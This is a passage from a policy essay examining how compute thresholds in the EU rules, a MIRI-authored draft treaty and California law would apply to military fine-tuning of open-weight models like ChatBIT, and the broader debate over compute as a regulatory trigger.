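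The third question could still apply if the original developer had warned against the modification, or if the model had become much better at tasks in a high-risk field. Heavy use of compute would be another sign. The paper suggests starting with a high threshold for this, such as 10% of the threshold that determines which original models the rules cover. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that would be 10^24 FLOP, about 80,000 times the estimate for ChatBIT.

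This test suits military fine-tuning better than a compute threshold does, because it directly covers safeguards and dangerous tasks. But it relies on modifiers to judge their own work and register, which a foreign army wouldn't do. The plan to wait for evidence of harm also suits military use poorly, because Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models of any kind, and armed forces are especially unlikely to report theirs.

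### A separate limit on post-training

Another approach keeps counting compute but uses lower thresholds. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The draft treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training.

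The separate limit exists because companies have already released the weights of many powerful models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using the released models, but could stop large modifications to them.

The table shows how the draft would treat a post-training run, with the equivalent amount of full fine-tuning for a 70-billion-parameter model.

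| Post-training run | Treatment | Training text | Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 24 billion tokens | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 24 to 240 billion tokens | 18 to 183 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 240 billion tokens | More than 183 days |

The draft would require any group of chips larger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues say 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which assumes they run at full rated speed.

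All five documented military adaptations would be in the first row. The largest central estimate, for EdgeRunner 20B, is 1% of the monitoring threshold and 0.1% of the prohibition threshold. ChatBIT's is about 0.1% of the monitoring threshold, and eight H100s could stay outside the monitored facilities. The highest estimate for any of the five, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, is a fifth of the monitoring threshold.

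The post-training limit is also higher than the EU's lowest normal threshold for modifications, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but crossing the EU's threshold only brings duties, whereas the treaty would ban the training. The draft differs more in whom it covers, because governments would promise not to exceed the limits themselves, and the article on training has no military exemption. An army that wanted to use more than 10^22 FLOP to train a model on a large intelligence archive would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and would have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to the data. Few armies would accept this, so most would probably stay below 10^22 FLOP or break the treaty. The article doesn't say whether several runs on the same model count together, so an army might also divide its training into smaller runs.

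Few other proposals address post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and ways of verifying them. Four include compute thresholds, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues has a numerical limit on post-training. The other three would ban training above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

A threshold low enough to catch every documented case would have to be around 10^18 FLOP. A single H100 at 40% utilisation reaches that in about 42 minutes, for less than a dollar at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Such a rule would cover students' coursework as well as military projects, and inspectors would still have to tell them apart.

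### The argument over compute thresholds

The wider dispute about compute thresholds has mostly concerned frontier models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker's 2024 argument that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes rapidly, which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is strongest against laws that attach duties to a number and never update it. Heim and Koessler defended thresholds the same year, but only as a first filter, and they didn't recommend such laws either.

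Critics have since gained better evidence from reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved through reinforcement learning and the use of more compute on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold regimes attach no duties to the compute used to run a finished model, so an army that let an unmodified model work longer on each answer would have no duties under them for doing so.

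Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that developers were reaching the limit of what larger pre-training runs could achieve, which would undermine laws based on the size of those runs. That assessment may have been premature. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with GPT-6. Compute may still help identify which companies are at the frontier, even as it becomes a worse guide to individual models.

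Defenders also reply that nobody has found a better measure to apply in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but say no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that no other property of a model has proved a better trigger, which is partly why they want to regulate companies instead. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and the most suitable approach for now.

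Supporters of thresholds can also argue that thresholds were never meant to detect weapons work. California's 10^26 figure in SB 1047 was a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4, and Caputo describes tracking compute as a way to focus on the large companies that can best bear the cost of regulation. Missing ChatBIT doesn't mean that a threshold with that purpose has failed.

This is a good defence of the thresholds for original models. It works less well for the EU's rule on modifications, because the underlying legal test is whether a modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, and a small fine-tune can do that. A rule about purpose suits weapons work better, even though it is hard to prove what a supplier knew. American law already follows roughly this division. California uses compute to identify frontier developers, while federal export controls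 deal with foreign military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.
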